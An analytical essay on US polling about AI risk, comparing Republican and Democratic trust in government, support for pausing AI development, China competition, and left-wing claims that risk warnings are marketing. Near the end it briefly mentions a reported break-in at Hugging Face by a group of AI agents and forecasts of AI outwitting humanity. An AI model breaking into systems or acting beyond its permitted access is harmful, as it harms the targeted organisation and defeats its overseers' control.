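Republicans might have become more confident because they approve of Trump's light rules, not because they trust the people in charge. Someone who wants few rules may consider regulation "effective" when there is very little of it. That would also explain why Republicans distrust the EU, whose rules are stricter. But there were also few binding federal rules for AI in April 2023, when Republicans had little confidence in the government. The change of president therefore probably explains more of the increase in confidence. Even so, 61% of Republicans still had little or no confidence in the government on AI in February 2026.

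In August 2023, when Biden was president, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to believe that AI could someday threaten humanity. They became the less worried party only after the presidency changed hands, or shortly before. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of federal power had led Republicans to doubt AI risk, since their doubts should then have been strongest when the new powers would have gone to a Democrat. However, other things changed over the same years, including what Republican leaders said about AI.

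Unlike confidence in government, confidence in scientists changed little in either party when the presidency changed hands, according to Pew surveys from the autumn of 2024 and the autumn of 2025. Democrats would therefore probably be readier than Republicans to believe a report of AI danger from university scientists under any president. If a federal agency published the report, Republicans would probably have been much more doubtful than Democrats in 2024 and slightly less doubtful in 2026.

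### Accepting the risk but not the slowdown

Politico's September 2026 poll is the clearest sign that many Americans take AI risk seriously without agreeing to slow down. The London research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for the poll. According to Goddard's summary, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it would be acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and possibly falling behind other countries. Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritise staying ahead of countries such as China.

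*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives figures by how people voted in 2024, and Blaze News adds the share who did not know.

| Answer | Trump voters | Harris voters | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| Pause AI development | 44% | 58% | 14 |
| Continue AI development | 40% | 28% | 12 |
| Don't know whether to pause or continue | 16% | 13% | 3 |

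The 10-point gap in belief that AI poses a risk is too small to explain the 14-point gap in support for a pause. Even if believing in the risk made people 50 percentage points more likely to support a pause, a 10-point gap in belief would produce only a 5-point gap in support. The rest must have other causes, and the wish to stay ahead of China is an obvious candidate.

Someone can believe AI is dangerous and still oppose a pause. Two voters, for example, might agree on all the facts. Both think the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if American companies carry on, and that a pause would lower it only to 6% because Chinese companies would carry on. Both also think a pause would raise the chance of China gaining a lasting lead from 20% to 50%. If a catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm, the pause prevents 0.04 × 100 = 4 units of expected harm.

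The two voters believe the same evidence and differ only in how bad they think a Chinese lead would be. The first counts it as 10 units of harm, so the expected harm from the pause is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, which is low enough for that voter to support it. The second counts it as 20 units, so the expected harm is 6 units, and that voter opposes the pause.

The published percentages do not show how many Trump voters both saw at least a moderate risk and wanted to continue. The share would be zero only if the 40% who wanted to continue were exactly the same people as the 40% who did not see at least a moderate risk. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be 24% (0.60 × 0.40). The true share is probably between these two figures, and Politico could calculate it from the individual responses.

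People who want the United States to stay ahead of China also have a reason to hope that the danger is exaggerated, which could affect what they believe. This would be solution aversion without any dislike of regulation, because the solution they want to avoid is delay. It may explain some of the 10-point gap on risk.

Pollsters could distinguish concern about China from dislike of regulation by asking about two kinds of pause, one that only American companies observe and one that China also joins under inspection. People worried about falling behind should find the joint pause much more acceptable, while people who dislike regulation should object to it at least as much as to the American one, since it would add an international agreement to the national rules.

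Other polls suggest that Americans do not put competition with China first. In AP-NORC's October poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate China and economic growth as highly important, while Democrats were more likely to rate environmental harm that way. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose developing AI carefully over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

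That seems inconsistent with the 40% of Trump voters who, nine months later, wanted development to continue. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Careful development does not require anyone to stop, so a voter can choose it and still expect to beat China, whereas a pause clearly risks falling behind. Many Republicans may want precautions as long as the country keeps its lead.

People can also accept an extreme risk and give it little thought. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI off their list. Perhaps they thought that nothing could be done, or cared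 more about prices. Some may not have firmly believed what they told the pollster, in which case polls overstate how far either party has accepted the risk.

### Company hype and the left

On the left, people who dismiss AI risk tend to distrust the companies that warn of it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the case for this distrust in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, arguing that "AI" is largely a marketing term and that people who promise a paradise and people who predict extinction both exaggerate what the products can do. Bender also co-wrote a 2021 paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string together likely words without understanding them.

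These critics want more regulation, so dislike of regulation cannot explain their scepticism. When an open letter called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, Bender and three of her coauthors on the 2021 paper replied that it focused on imaginary dangers and ignored present ones, such as the exploitation of workers. They asked for rules requiring companies to be open about their systems and accountable for them. Opponents of regulation who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture are equally suspicious of the warnings, but they think the companies exaggerate the dangers to bring about regulation rather than to attract customers.

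The suspicion that warnings about AI are advertising has some basis, because saying a product is powerful enough to be dangerous also promotes it as powerful. But dismissing the warnings for that reason gives a reader no evidence that AI is safe.

Some warnings also come from people with no product to sell. Landymore reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and said that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". The resignation does not prove that the researcher is right, but it is hard to explain as advertising.

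Software can cause damage without understanding what it is doing, so even if language models only imitate text, that is no reason to doubt that a group of agents broke into Hugging Face. It may be a reason to doubt forecasts in which AI forms its own plans and outwits humanity.

Not every sceptic on the left blames marketing. *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, a commentary on the Politico poll from the left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo, warned against treating majority opinion as a guide to whether AI will cause extinction. It took the result as a sign of how much Americans fear and dislike AI. The commentary expressed doubt about a forecast, without claiming that anyone invented the danger or that a reported incident did not happen.

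There is little sign that most Democrats share the view that AI risk is hype. In the Politico poll, 26% of all respondents thought AI leaders' warnings of existential risk were a marketing stunt, but neither Landymore nor Blaze News breaks this figure down by vote. Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk, and in Engagious' focus groups, liberals but not conservatives found AI executives' warnings fairly convincing.

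Democrats have also become more suspicious of AI companies without becoming less worried about AI. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026 the figure had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. Polls show Democrats' concern about AI rising or holding steady over these years. It should have fallen if distrust of companies mainly led people to dismiss warnings as hype, so for most Democrats that distrust seems to be a reason to fear what the companies are building.

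The 26% figure also measures opinions of executives' motives, and a person can think a warning is marketing and still believe the danger is real. To learn whether this suspicion extends to evidence, a pollster would have to ask people who call the warnings marketing whether they believe the break-in happened, and report the answers by party.
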